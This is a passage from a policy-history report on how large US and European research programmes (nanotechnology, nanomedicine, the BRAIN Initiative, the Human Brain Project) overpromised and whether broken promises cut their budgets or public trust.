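The act did not ban molecular manufacturing. Some of Drexler's supporters say that US policy excluded it, which readers sometimes take to mean a legal ban. But the act never mentions molecular manufacturing, and an agency could have funded it as research into the "control and manipulation" of matter at the nanoscale. Congress had dropped a study of whether anyone could build molecular machines, but it still ordered a second study, on responsible development, that was to consider the risks of "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices".

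The change still hurt Drexler, because a favourable study would have given agencies a reason to fund his approach, and even an unfavourable one would have settled some of the argument.

### Did Congress think it was buying Drexler's machines?

The best evidence for Drexler's side is what politicians said. On 20 November 2003, the day the House passed the final bill, Representative Michael Burgess of Texas spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution*, a 2005 editorial in The New Atlantis, quotes a Democrat who looked forward to materials and devices "fashioned atom by atom", and concludes that Congress clearly wanted to spend at least some money on molecular manufacturing. Yet the Foresight Institute found that none of the two dozen presentations at the NNI's 2003 conference discussed it.

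These quotations don't show why Congress first funded the programme in 2000, because the speakers were debating a law in 2003. The chemists also used "atom by atom" as a slogan. *Nanotechnology*, a brochure with the subtitle "Shaping the World Atom by Atom", quotes Smalley on its first page, so a member of Congress could have picked up the phrase from him. Burgess's remark about self-replication is harder to attribute to the chemists, because only Drexler's side was offering that.

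Jones made the case against this reading in 2010, in a comment on an article by Adam Keiper of The New Atlantis. He called the story of a vision that chemists had hijacked a "futurists' fable" and gave several reasons:

- Feynman's lecture was a loose set of ideas, and industry had already used some of them, for example to make the layered materials in white LEDs and DVD players.
- Drexler deserved more credit for originality than the story gave him, because he had drawn on biology far more than Feynman had.
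- The machines inside living cells work by different principles from scaled-down gears and arms, so Drexler had drawn the wrong lessons from them.
- Only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research was happening in the United States, and elsewhere hardly anyone cared about the American quarrel.

Jones is persuasive about the science and its history, but he says little about what members of Congress believed. The programme's planning history is more direct evidence against his opponents. According to the National Research Council, staff from several agencies had been meeting since November 1996 to coordinate nanoscale research, and they prepared the NNI through workshops and expert reports. They seem to have wanted a broad programme in the physical sciences from the beginning, so there was no programme built around Drexler's ideas for anyone to hijack.

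Drexler's vision probably helped sell the NNI, since it made the field exciting and some members of Congress repeated parts of it. But Smalley and Clinton never promised a molecular factory. Drexler's supporters can fairly complain that advocates benefited from his vision while rejecting it, though this is different from breaking a promise.

### The 2006 review

The 2003 law that required regular reviews of the NNI gave the National Academies a broad mandate to assess the programme, but the only technical feasibility study it ordered was on self-assembly. The National Research Council examined molecular manufacturing anyway. Its committee held a workshop for supporters and sceptics in February 2005, and one reviewer said that if the committee ignored the subject, "we can all go home!" The committee published its findings in 2006, in the first of the required reviews.

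The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions molecular manufacturing systems could perform, how fast they would work or how many errors they would make. Unlike Smalley, it did not call molecular manufacturing impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

Drexler summarised the committee's conclusion on his blog as a finding that his analysis was based on accepted science and that the research "deserves support". Keiper called that a fair summary. It is fair but generous, because the committee said that calculations can't settle the question, which doesn't amount to endorsing them.

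In 2008 DARPA began supporting Zyvex, a Texas company whose founder wanted to build Drexler's machines, for more modest work on placing atoms on silicon. The amount was tiny compared with the NNI's annual budget of well over a billion dollars. Keiper therefore overstated the case slightly when he wrote in 2010 that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the basic experiments the committee wanted.

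### Forecasts and results

In 2001 the National Science Foundation estimated that the world market for nanotechnology products and services would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. Lux Research, a consulting firm, predicted $2.6 trillion by 2014.

Whether the first forecast came true depends on what counts as a nanotechnology sale. Lux later reported that sales of "nano-enabled" products had passed $1 trillion in 2013, two years early. Another firm, BCC Research, put the nanotechnology market at about $26 billion in 2014. The main difference is that Lux counted the full price of finished goods. For a $30,000 car with $50 of nanoscale coating, Lux's method adds $30,000, while a narrower count adds $50. Even by Lux's method, sales in 2014 fell well short of $2.6 trillion.

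The planners' own targets are more useful for judging the programme than a forecast that can be right, or wrong by a factor of forty, depending on the method. The planners expected somebody to demonstrate the first terabit memory chip in a laboratory by 2006, but manufacturers brought chips of that capacity to market only around 2018. The plan warned that its later results would "depend on regular increases in funding", which Congress largely provided.

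Clinton's three examples have had mixed results after 26 years. A few memory cards that would fit inside a sugar cube can now hold the text of the Library of Congress's books, by common estimates, although the electronics industry would have pursued smaller memory without the NNI. Individual carbon nanotubes are far more than ten times as strong as steel, but nobody can buy a beam made of such a material. Doctors still can't routinely find tumours of a few cells. A scan can detect a tumour a centimetre across, but a tumour that size contains at least a hundred million cells. Clinton said "20 or more years", so his defenders can fairly say there is still time.

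Smalley's forecast had not come true by its 2019 deadline. Doctors have many more targeted drugs than they did in 1999, but they still give chemotherapy to many patients, including most people with the most common aggressive form of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, the disease Smalley had.

The programme has produced other results. *A Progress Check* (2021), an admiring blog post, lists quantum devices that government laboratories built with near-atomic precision, and a nanocrystal HIV drug that helped remove the virus from the genomes of living animals. These are real achievements, but an agency's list of its best projects doesn't show what the same money would have produced elsewhere.

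None of this seems to have cost the NNI much money:

| Fiscal year | Federal nanotechnology budget |
|---|---|
| 1999 | $255 million |
| 2001 | $464 million |
| 2003 | $774 million |
| 2010 | about $1.9 billion |
| 2020 | $1.4 billion (request) |
| 2025 | about $2.2 billion (request) |

The 2025 figure, from the Biden administration's last budget, was about a fifth below the 2010 level after inflation. The spending authorisations in the 2003 law ended in fiscal 2008. Bills to renew them failed in three Congresses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, but agencies kept funding the research from their ordinary budgets. By 2023 the programme had spent more than $40 billion.

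### The permeability hypothesis

Nanomedicine is a clearer case of a promise that persisted despite poor evidence. On 13 September 2004 the National Cancer Institute launched a five-year, $144 million alliance for cancer nanotechnology. *Nano-Bio-Genesis* (2007), a history of the field, describes a discussion at the launch that included Smalley and Andrew von Eschenbach, the institute's director, who wanted to end death from cancer by 2015.

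Much of the field relied on a hypothesis that two Japanese pharmacologists, Yasuhiro Matsumura and Hiroshi Maeda, proposed in 1986. Tumours grow blood vessels quickly and badly, so the vessel walls have gaps. Particles too large to leave a healthy vessel can escape through these gaps into the tumour. The tumour also drains fluid poorly, so the particles stay there. Researchers called this the enhanced permeability and retention effect. If it worked in patients, a company could send a drug to a tumour simply by attaching it to a particle of the right size.

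Matsumura and Maeda had seen a drug build up in this way in mice. But the tumours researchers implant in mice often grow within weeks to a large fraction of the animal's size, while human tumours usually take years to grow and vary much more. As early as 1992, the pharmacologist Len Seymour noted that disappointing results with liposomes (tiny fatty capsules) had discouraged research on this kind of targeting.

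Interest grew after 2000 anyway. Declan Kuch, a scholar of science and technology, argues that NNI money changed the hypothesis's prospects. His *When the Spell Breaks* quotes the phrase "Nano scale [is] magic scale" from early calls for NNI proposals. Researchers who had been developing drug carriers under other names could now call their work nanomedicine. By the mid-2010s, cancer treatments made up about 40 per cent of the value of nanoscale drugs.

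The best-known company to rely on the effect was BIND Therapeutics, which the MIT engineer Robert Langer founded with Omid Farokhzad in 2006. It had raised nearly $70 million by the end of 2007. In an early trial, two of three patients showed some response, which the company considered promising enough for three larger trials. BIND cited the effect in its prospectus when it sold shares to the public in 2013. The larger trials showed little or no benefit, and BIND filed for bankruptcy in 2016. Pfizer bought what was left for $40 million.

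Heath had given the Senate Commerce Committee a similarly hopeful example in about 2008, when he said that Smalley's prediction was already coming true. A patient with advanced pancreatic cancer, whom doctors had expected to live two or three months, was free of cancer almost two years after joining an early trial of a nanoparticle drug. One patient's recovery can't show that the prediction was coming true, especially in a trial designed mainly to test safety. In 2016 the same drug failed a larger trial in kidney cancer.

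Kuch believes that scientists failed to correct the error themselves because too many people had a stake in it, and that it took BIND's bankruptcy to correct it. He may give the bankruptcy too much credit. In April 2016, before BIND filed for bankruptcy, researchers at the University of Toronto published an analysis of ten years of animal experiments, which found that typically only 0.7 per cent of the injected particles reached the tumour. Scientists could check the hypothesis themselves, but they took 30 years to do so on that scale.

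Later that year the drug-delivery researcher Fabienne Danhier wrote that the effect "works in rodents but not in humans". That is probably too sweeping, because scans have shown particles gathering in some patients' tumours. But the effect is too unreliable to be a good basis for a general cancer treatment.

The National Cancer Institute had stopped funding its main nanotechnology centres by late 2019. Within about a year, the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines against COVID-19 had restored the field's reputation. Both use fatty nanoparticles to carry genetic instructions into cells, and Langer co-founded Moderna. The vaccines were a major success for nanoscale drug delivery, but they don't rely on the permeability effect or treat cancer.

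### Who bore the cost

Most of the people who made the large promises faced few consequences for them. Smalley died before the date he had predicted, Clinton left office within a year of his speech, and Langer's reputation survived BIND's failure. The company's investors and staff lost more, and presumably so did patients who joined trials of drugs that didn't help them.

Drexler lost the most, as government nanotechnology grew into a billion-dollar programme without him, and Modzelewski dismissed his ideas as "comic relief", according to The New Atlantis. He later moved to Oxford and worked on AI. He lost support because many chemists thought he was wrong, and because his honesty about the dangers made him an awkward ally for people seeking money. This differs from losing credibility over an unmet promise, because nobody had given him a federal programme in which to fail.

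The word "nanotechnology" also stopped referring mainly to Drexler's proposal. A Japanese engineer, Norio Taniguchi, had used it for very precise machining in 1974, but in the late 1980s most people who knew the word had learned it from Drexler. By 2004 companies were using it to sell sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers. Drexler's supporters began to write "molecular nanotechnology" or "molecular manufacturing" when they meant his proposal, and he later called it "atomically precise manufacturing".

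## The BRAIN Initiative and the gap between presidential and scientific promises

Barack Obama asked his audience to imagine what brain science could do, much as Bill Clinton had done for nanotechnology at Caltech thirteen years earlier. Obama talked about Alzheimer's disease, wounded veterans and jobs, while the scientists who planned the research wrote mostly about tools for mapping and recording brain cells. Whether the BRAIN Initiative kept its promises therefore depends largely on whether it is judged by Obama's promises or the scientists'.

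### What Obama said and what the scientists wrote

Obama first mentioned the idea in his State of the Union speech on 12 February 2013, while arguing against automatic spending cuts that were about to take effect. After claiming that every dollar invested in mapping the human genome had returned $140 to the economy, he said that "our scientists are mapping the human brain to unlock the answers to Alzheimer's" (*Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, 2013).

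Obama was more careful when he launched the programme on 2 April. In *BRAIN Initiative Announcement* (2013), he said the work would not be easy and that public investments in research "don't always pay off". He asked his listeners to imagine families who no longer felt helpless against Parkinson's disease, or someone with a prosthetic limb playing the piano, and called this "what we're hoping for". But he also said the new knowledge "could be" transformative and then changed this to "will be", much as Clinton had done at Caltech.

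The White House left the scientific goals to a group led by two neuroscientists, Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University and William Newsome of Stanford. Fourteen months after the launch, the group delivered a ten-year plan, NIH's *BRAIN 2025* (2014). The group wanted to study circuits, which are thousands or millions of connected nerve cells that work together. Researchers could already study single neurons or scan the whole brain at low resolution, but Bargmann said most cognition occurs "somewhere in between", according to Live Science's *Ambitious Brain-Mapping Project's Science Goals Revealed*.

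The group set seven goals. Scientists would catalogue the brain's cell types, map the connections between them, record their activity, and change that activity to see what it causes. They would also develop better theories, study people who had brain implants for medical reasons, and combine all of this to explain how the brain produces thought and behaviour.

| | Obama, 2013 | The scientists' plan, 2014 |
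|---|---|---|
| Main aim | "Answers to Alzheimer's" and a "dynamic picture of the brain in action" | Tools for studying circuits, then discoveries that use them |
| Disease | Relief from Parkinson's, epilepsy, brain injury and PTSD, as things to imagine | New treatments likely "in the longer term" |
| Timetable | None | Ten years from fiscal 2016, with the first five mainly for technology |
| Money | About $100 million from three agencies in the first year | $4.5 billion over ten years for the NIH alone |
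| Economy | $140 back for each genome dollar, and perhaps millions of new jobs | Neurotechnology industries that "could someday rival" biotechnology |

The scientists wrote that the programme was not "a clinically-directed endeavor", and they left treatment trials to the NIH's disease institutes. About Alzheimer's, they said only that imitating the effect of lost cells might help patients. Researchers would first have to find out what that effect was and build a device to reproduce it.

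BRAIN 2025, the initiative's scientific plan, was less modest about understanding the brain. It compared the programme to Apollo and to Galileo's telescope, and said the most important outcome "will be a comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function". It also admitted that combining the necessary measurements was "immensely difficult even for one circuit". Judged by the plan's own account of the field, a comprehensive understanding within ten years was an overpromise.

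Some scientists talked about cures too. When Francis Collins, the geneticist who directed the NIH, accepted the plan, he predicted that "new treatments and even cures" would follow, CenterWatch reported. Collins had to defend the NIH's budget as well as its science, and like Obama he described the programme by what it might eventually do for patients. A second group of scientists later reviewed the plan for the NIH and subtitled their report "From Cells to Circuits, Toward Cures" (NIH 2019).

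### Where the $140 came from

The number comes from a 2011 study by the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation in Ohio. The Life Technologies Foundation, which belonged to a company that sold gene-sequencing equipment, paid for the study. Battelle put federal spending on the Human Genome Project at $3.8 billion, or $5.6 billion in 2010 prices. It estimated that the project and the research and industry around it had produced $796 billion of economic output between 1988 and 2010. Dividing that output by the inflation-adjusted spending gives roughly 141.

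They used an input-output model, which follows money as it passes from one part of the economy to another. If the government pays a technician $50,000 to sequence DNA, the model counts her salary, the income of the firms that supply her laboratory, and whatever she and their employees spend in shops. It would count the same things even if her work turned out to be useless. The economist Bruce Weinberg made this objection in *What is the Human Genome Worth?*, Drake's May 2011 article for *Nature*. He said the salaries of the people who sequenced the genome were costs of the project, not benefits.

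Battelle's team also compared spending up to 2003 with output up to 2010, although the government had kept paying for genome research in between. In June 2013 they revised the study, putting total federal spending at $14.5 billion and output at $965 billion. Levitan (2015) pointed out in *Obama Juices the Genome Numbers* that this is about $66 of output for every dollar spent. But the headline figure from the same revision was $178, according to Cossins in *Genomics Investment Boosts US Economy*, because the team credited all the output to the original project.

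A proper calculation of the return on research would count only what the research added. If companies would have sequenced the genome anyway a few years later, the public project should get credit for those few years, not for the whole industry. The calculation would also subtract everyone's costs, including those of other countries, and compare the result with what else the money could have done. Martin Grueber, of Battelle's team, told Drake that they "weren't getting engaged in that discussion".

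In a reply to Zuhn (2011) on a patent-law blog, someone evidently on the team conceded that the ratio was "prone to misinterpretation" and was not a return as an investor would use the word. NHGRI, the NIH's genome institute, nevertheless called it a "return on investment", and Obama said at the BRAIN Initiative's launch that $1 of investment had brought "$140.00 in return".

Economists had criticised the figure almost two years before Obama used it, and he repeated it in January 2015, long after Battelle had revised it. The genome project may still have been a good investment, and Weinberg called its value "unquestionable". But the $140 figure is a better example of an overpromise than anything Obama said about Alzheimer's, because he presented it as a measured fact, used it to ask for money, and left his listeners to assume that brain research would bring a similar return.

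### Objections before there were any results

A few scientists had published a proposal for a "Brain Activity Map" in 2012, but many of their colleagues apparently knew nothing about it. A neuroscientist blogging as Scicurious wrote in Scientific American's *The BRAIN Initiative* that she and others first heard of the map in the State of the Union. After the launch, she complained that the programme had a fancy name and no goals. She warned that people would be looking at "a pile of empty promises" in ten years if the planners did not choose goals carefully.

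Erin McKiernan, another neuroscientist, told Fierce Biotech that the goals should have come before the announcement. She also doubted the science, because the earlier proposals had described recording every signal from every neuron, which nobody was close to doing in a human brain.

The science writer Carl Zimmer thought the money did not match the rhetoric. PBS quoted him as saying that Obama had sketched out cures for Alzheimer's and then announced $100 million, which felt like "a very soft launch". But Obama had said at the launch only that doctors still could not cure Alzheimer's. If an experienced science writer thought the president had raised the prospect of a cure, other listeners probably did too.

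John Horgan made the most fundamental criticism in Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense*. He objected to the comparison supporters liked to make between brain mapping and the genome project. Biologists had worked out the genetic code decades before they sequenced the genome, but nobody knew the neural code, the rules by which electrical signals in the brain become perceptions and memories.

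Suppose a neuron can fire (1) or stay silent (0) in each of six short intervals. It fires three times in both 010101 and 100011, so the two patterns mean the same thing if only the rate of firing matters, but they could mean different things if the timing matters. Researchers had evidence for several kinds of neural code, and the brain might use all of them. Horgan recalled that Torsten Wiesel, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on vision, had said in 1998 that scientists would need at least a century to understand the brain. Horgan feared that the big projects would disappoint people and harm the credibility of neuroscience.

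This is a strong argument against promising cures or a comprehensive theory by 2025, but a much weaker one against building better recording tools, since scientists will need to record many neurons at once to find out what the neural code is.

Bargmann had been one of the doubters. "Are we talking about central planning inside the Beltway?" she asked in *Nature*, saying that creative science was bottom-up. Scientific American's *When It's Brains, It Pours ($$$$$)* called putting her in charge of the goals a "brilliant move". The appointment does seem to have helped, because her group insisted that the programme should add to existing neuroscience, not replace it. The article was unusually relaxed about exaggeration. It admitted that the programme might do nothing for Alzheimer's or Parkinson's and that its supporters had used hype to sell it, but answered "So what?", arguing that the tools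 would be worth the money anyway.

On 11 June 2014, six days after the BRAIN Initiative's plan came out, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, attacked it in *President's BRAIN Initiative is Set Up to Fail* (2014). The institute compared the initiative to building rockets and promising the moon. It then asked for a bigger programme of its own, at $2 billion a year, with which "we will achieve the goals of curing diseases". The institute fairly criticised the mismatch between plan and promise, but it responded with a larger promise and no better evidence.

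### What the programme had delivered by 2026

The plan's ten years ended in September 2025, so its goals can fairly be judged. The catalogue of cells has gone best. In 2023, BRAIN-funded teams published an atlas of the whole mouse brain with about 5,300 cell types and a first draft of a human brain atlas with more than 3,000. The human draft relied on tissue from only a handful of donors.

Mapping connections has gone well in small brains. The Transmitter's *$278 million cut in BRAIN Initiative funding leaves neuroscientists in limbo* says the programme helped fund FlyWire, which mapped the fruit fly's brain of about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 another team, with money from the BRAIN Initiative and an intelligence agency, published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain.

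In 2014 the initiative's planners wrote that researchers could record from hundreds of neurons at once, and looked forward to recording from millions. In 2021 researchers at Rockefeller University recorded from about a million neurons in a mouse with a new kind of microscope. It took only about two readings a second, too slow to follow individual nerve impulses, which last about a thousandth of a second. Neuropixels probes, which many laboratories now use, are much faster but record from far fewer cells. Private funders, some of them partners in the initiative, paid for most of the first version of the probes.

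Nobody has the comprehensive understanding of mental function that the planners called their most important outcome. The programme's researchers have collected nearly 12 petabytes of data in nine separate archives, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers 'dream big' amid shifts in leadership, funding*. The programme's road map for the next decade, published in November 2025, makes connecting these archives a priority and lists therapies aimed at particular circuits as still to be achieved.

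There are some treatments, but it is hard to say how much credit the programme deserves for them:

- In February 2025 US regulators approved a deep brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease that adjusts itself to the patient's brain signals. BRAIN grants had supported some of the earlier research, and the manufacturer, Medtronic, sponsored the main trial.
- Experimental implants, some of which researchers developed with BRAIN money, have let a few paralysed people speak through a computer.
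- Caregiver Action Network (2026) published a letter to Congress that credits "public investment" with the first approved device for stimulating the spinal cord without surgery. This does not show how much of that investment came from the BRAIN Initiative.

Miller, Chen and colleagues (2024), a group of nine neuroscientists, argued in *The BRAIN Initiative* that such discoveries and treatments prove the programme's success. They know the field well, but they were writing to oppose a budget cut, and at least one of them depended partly on the programme's grants.

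The scientists therefore delivered many of the maps and tools they promised, but fell far short on understanding the brain. Less has come of the president's hopes, for which he set no deadline. Two drugs that modestly slow Alzheimer's reached the market in 2023 and 2024, but they came from decades of work on a protein called amyloid, and the BRAIN Initiative contributed little to them. The piano-playing prosthesis is closer than it was, but patients still can't get one from a doctor.

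### Why the budget fell in 2024

The NIH's BRAIN budget combines a base amount that Congress sets every year with extra payments that it fixed in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The extra payments ran from fiscal 2017 to fiscal 2026 and varied a great deal from year to year.

| Fiscal year | Base ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 46 | – | 46 |
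| 2015 | 85 | – | 85 |
| 2016 | 155 | – | 155 |
| 2017 | 252 | 10 | 262 |
| 2018 | 314 | 86 | 400 |
| 2019 | 314 | 115 | 429 |
| 2020 | 360 | 140 | 500 |
| 2021 | 460 | 100 | 560 |
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The immediate cause of the $278 million fall in the total in 2024 was a scheduled drop of the same size in the Cures Act payment, but Congress had made the fall much worse a year earlier. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* explains that when the Cures Act payment rose by $298 million in 2023, Congress took the opportunity to cut the base by $238 million. The programme still grew that year, so the cut did no immediate harm. But Congress did not restore the base when the payment shrank in 2024. With the base at its 2022 level, the programme would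 have had $640 million that year.

General cuts to the NIH do not explain the BRAIN Initiative's 41 per cent loss in 2024. The NIH's whole budget fell by $368 million that year, or 0.8 per cent, mainly because of the Cures Act schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*. Pressure on federal spending probably made the loss harder to reverse. A 2023 law limited growth in discretionary spending for fiscal 2025 to 1 per cent, The Transmitter reported. The Senate wanted to return the programme to its 2023 level that year, but the House did not include the money in its bill, according to The Transmitter's *U.S. BRAIN Initiative set to lose $81 million this year*.

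There is little sign that disappointment played a part. Congress wrote the payment schedule in 2016, when the ten-year plan had barely started. In 2023 it cut the programme's base funding but still gave the programme its largest total budget ever. Some members may have lost interest because no cures had appeared, but they don't seem to have said so. The scientists had asked for $4.5 billion for fiscal 2016 to 2025, and the NIH received about $4.3 billion, although inflation made it worth less than they had planned.

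After the cut, the programme kept paying existing grants but cancelled several new funding opportunities in May 2024, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists reeling from past cuts advocate for more BRAIN Initiative funding*. The cut also brought back talk of cures. When John Ngai, the programme's director, argued for restoring the money, he wrote of "bringing cures to those who need it within our lifetime", a more definite promise than any in the programme's founding plan.

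The budget recovered to $429 million in 2026, as Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reported, mostly because that year's Cures Act payment, the last one scheduled, was larger. In The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*, a former adviser to the programme said the end of the Cures Act money was "not a surprise". The House's fiscal 2027 bill does not replace the payments, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats.

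### The Human Brain Project

Europe's equivalent, the Human Brain Project, had a much rougher start. In January 2013 the European Union chose it for an award that IAI's *The Problematic Rise of Big Neuro* puts at €1 billion. Its leader, Henry Markram of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, wanted to simulate the human brain in a computer. He had told a TED conference in 2009 that building a human brain was not impossible and that "we can do it in 10 years".

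The BRAIN Initiative never had a promise like this one, with a deadline and made by the person who would do the work. Haim Sompolinsky, a brain researcher, called the idea "a fantasy" and said that nothing would come close in a decade. Horgan objected that Markram's existing simulations could not see, remember or decide anything, so there was no way to tell whether they had captured what matters about a brain. Markram dismissed Horgan's criticism as "nonsense".

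The project's leaders had planned to drop cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought, from its core programme. In July 2014, more than 150 scientists protested in an open letter to the European Commission, and hundreds more signed it within weeks. They wrote that the project was too narrow and poorly managed, and that it might well fail to meet its goals. They asked for an independent review and said they would boycott the project's partner funding if the Commission did not respond.

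The project brought in Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of a German research centre, to mediate. His committee reported in March 2015 and largely agreed with the critics. It found that the project's leaders and the Commission had raised unrealistic expectations and that the project had lost scientific credibility as a result. It recommended that the project change its management, bring back cognitive neuroscience and concentrate on shared computing tools. Around the same time, the board voted to dissolve the three-man executive committee through which Markram had helped run the project.

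Marquardt's finding links exaggeration to a loss of belief more directly than anything in the BRAIN Initiative's history. But the protest began less than a year into the work, too early to say that the promise had failed. The signatories were reacting to a claim that many experts had never believed. Some also had their own reasons to be angry, because their field had just lost its place in the budget.

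The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and an online research platform called EBRAINS, but no simulated human brain. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist and early critic, told *Nature* that the project had produced pieces of the brain without a comprehensive picture.

Both programmes therefore ended up making mainly maps and tools. Bargmann's group had planned to concentrate on tools for the first five years and on discoveries after that, and had asked other neuroscientists for comments before finishing the plan. That consultation is probably one reason American neuroscientists did not revolt. Another is that the NIH awarded its money through open competitions, so a laboratory that lost one year could apply again the next.

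## Whether broken promises cut budgets, trust or careers

Of the four American programmes, only Strategic Computing lost funding in a way that broken promises might explain, and a new manager's preferences explain more of that loss. The table applies the four-part test to each programme.

| Programme | Promise | Did it fail on its own terms? | Backlash | Change in money | Most likely cause of the change |
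|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War on Cancer | Conquest of cancer by 1976, from campaigners and then Congress | Yes | Critical press coverage in 1975; "qualified failure" verdict in 1986 | Rose from about $690 million in 1975 to $815 million in 1977; lost nearly a fifth of its value from 1980 to 1983 | Inflation and restraint in domestic spending |
| Strategic Computing | Machines that plan and reason, with dated targets | Yes for machine intelligence, though DARPA ended some projects before their hardest targets were due | Public criticism of expert systems | Sharp cuts to AI from 1987; parallel computing gained | A new office director's priorities, with disappointment contributing |
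| National Nanotechnology Initiative | An end to chemotherapy by 2019 (Smalley); stronger materials and earlier cancer detection in 20 or more years (Clinton) | Yes for Smalley; too early to say for Clinton | Complaints from Drexler's supporters, but little from Congress | Rose from $464 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010; the 2025 request was a fifth lower after inflation | Political support for the rise; no clear cause for the later decline |
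| BRAIN Initiative | A comprehensive understanding of mental function (scientists); relief from brain disorders, undated (Obama) | Yes for understanding; Obama's hopes had no deadline | Complaints about vague goals in 2013 and 2014, before any results | Fell 41 per cent in 2024 | A payment schedule from 2016 and a cut to the base budget in 2023 |

In 2016, Congress scheduled the drop in the BRAIN Initiative's budget, before the scientists could have disappointed anyone. Of all the cases, this one has the best evidence that the drop was not punishment for broken promises. It also had the steepest fall in a single year, so it would probably look like the clearest case of punishment to anyone who saw only the promises and the budgets.

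The evidence is weaker for the other programmes. Inflation and the Reagan administration's budgets are enough to explain the National Cancer Institute's losses after 1980, though disappointment may also have contributed. At DARPA, much of the evidence is what people later remembered about Jack Schwartz's opinion of AI. Historians also disagree about why AI funding collapsed earlier. Julia Cramer, who studies science communication at Leiden University, uses AI as an example of hype followed by lean years, but Drahl notes in *The Ethics of Hyping Basic Science* that it isn't clear how far public disappointment caused them.

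A budget can also grow and still be smaller than it would have been without the broken promises. The cancer budget tripled in four years, then stopped growing in real terms in 1975. It might have grown faster without that year's bad press, or Congress might have slowed the increases anyway, since few agencies can triple their spending twice in a decade.

### Does collapse usually follow hype?

The best-known version of this belief is a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology consultancy Gartner, drew in 1995 to show how expectations for a new technology change over time. Expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment" and then slowly recover as people learn what the technology is good for. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* reports Fenn's account that she first meant the curve as a warning to companies that might buy too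 early. It later became a tool for timing investments, and Gartner now tells clients that it gives "a view of how a technology or application will evolve over time".

A field that has promised too much cannot count on the comeback that Gartner's hype curve predicts after a few bad years. In 2024 The Economist tested the curve using Gartner's own placements of dozens of technologies over the years and its own calculations. It found that perhaps a fifth went from excitement to despondency to widespread use. Many others came into wide use without a slump. Of the technologies that did slump, six in ten never recovered.

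If the fifth of technologies that completed the cycle are the same ones that escaped the trough, and they make up four in ten of those that fell into it, then about half of all the technologies fell in. By that rough calculation, a technology prominent enough for Gartner to track has about an even chance of a slump, and most slumps are permanent.

Academic tests of the hype cycle have also found problems. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) combined Gartner's charts from several years and reviewed the theory behind them. One difficulty is that the vertical axis can stand for either expectations or visibility, which can move in opposite directions because reporters may stop writing about a technology once it works and everybody has it. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for the curve in Gartner's own records and found that many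 of them didn't fit it. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine) examined several technologies, including gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the size of the peak and the depth of the slump varied a good deal.

Some evidence supports the hype cycle. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, describe a Dutch study of several thousand public statements about biofuels between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of a hype cycle in all three fuels it covered. But they complain that most research only checks whether such cycles exist, usually by counting patents, news stories or internet searches, and doesn't explain why expectations rise and fall. Expectations can fall without anyone breaking a promise, for example because a rival technology looks better or financial markets turn down.

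The curve also doesn't directly describe public research budgets. Expectations for cancer research fell in 1975 while its funding kept rising, and BRAIN's funding fell in 2024 without any obvious change in what people expected from neuroscience.

### The programmes nobody remembers

All four programmes were large, which is why historians wrote about them and why there are enough records to check. This makes them a poor sample. A modest proposal that Congress rejected in 1971 would have left few records, perhaps only a letter in someone's files, and historians rarely write about programmes whose leaders asked for little money, got it and did roughly what they had promised.

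Studying only the projects that were cut can make overpromising look more harmful than it was. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder receives 100 proposals, half of which overpromise. It funds 20 of the 50 exaggerated proposals and 10 of the 50 careful ones, and within ten years it cuts 8 of the 20 and 4 of the 10. The risk of a cut is 40 per cent in both groups, so overpromising makes no difference to it. But a historian who looked only at the 12 cuts would find that two-thirds of them followed an overpromise, and could easily conclude that overpromising made cuts more likely.

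The historian would also miss the main result, which is that 12 of the original 50 exaggerated proposals are still funded, compared with 6 of the original 50 careful ones.

The opposite error is also possible, because people may call a claim hype only after it has failed, and remember an equally reckless claim as visionary if it came true. A sample chosen this way leaves out everyone who exaggerated and got lucky, so it will make hype look more dangerous than it was.

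A fair comparison would start with every large proposal that one funder received over a period, including those it rejected. Experts who didn't know the outcomes would rate each claim against the evidence available at the time. Researchers would then follow each programme's budget for the same number of years, as a share of the funder's total, so that a general budget cut would not look like a punishment.

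The most informative programmes would be those that promised little and still missed their goals. Their losses would show the effect of failure alone, and any extra loss among programmes that overpromised and failed would be due to the exaggeration. The four histories aren't enough to separate these effects without such programmes for comparison. Rejected proposals are usually confidential, but funders can share them, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark did when it let researchers analyse its own for promotional language. A harder problem is that programmes on the scale of the War on Cancer are rare, and a funder may start only a few in a generation.

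### What surveys show about trust

Broken promises could damage trust even where they don't cut budgets. In *Hype and Public Trust in Science* (2013), the bioethicists Master and Resnik argued that this damage was mostly an assumption, although many scholars have written as if it were established. They said they knew of no published research showing that hype in biotechnology had lowered public trust. They also thought researchers should measure trust separately from enthusiasm. Someone could still believe that scientists are honest but decide that gene therapy isn't worth paying for.

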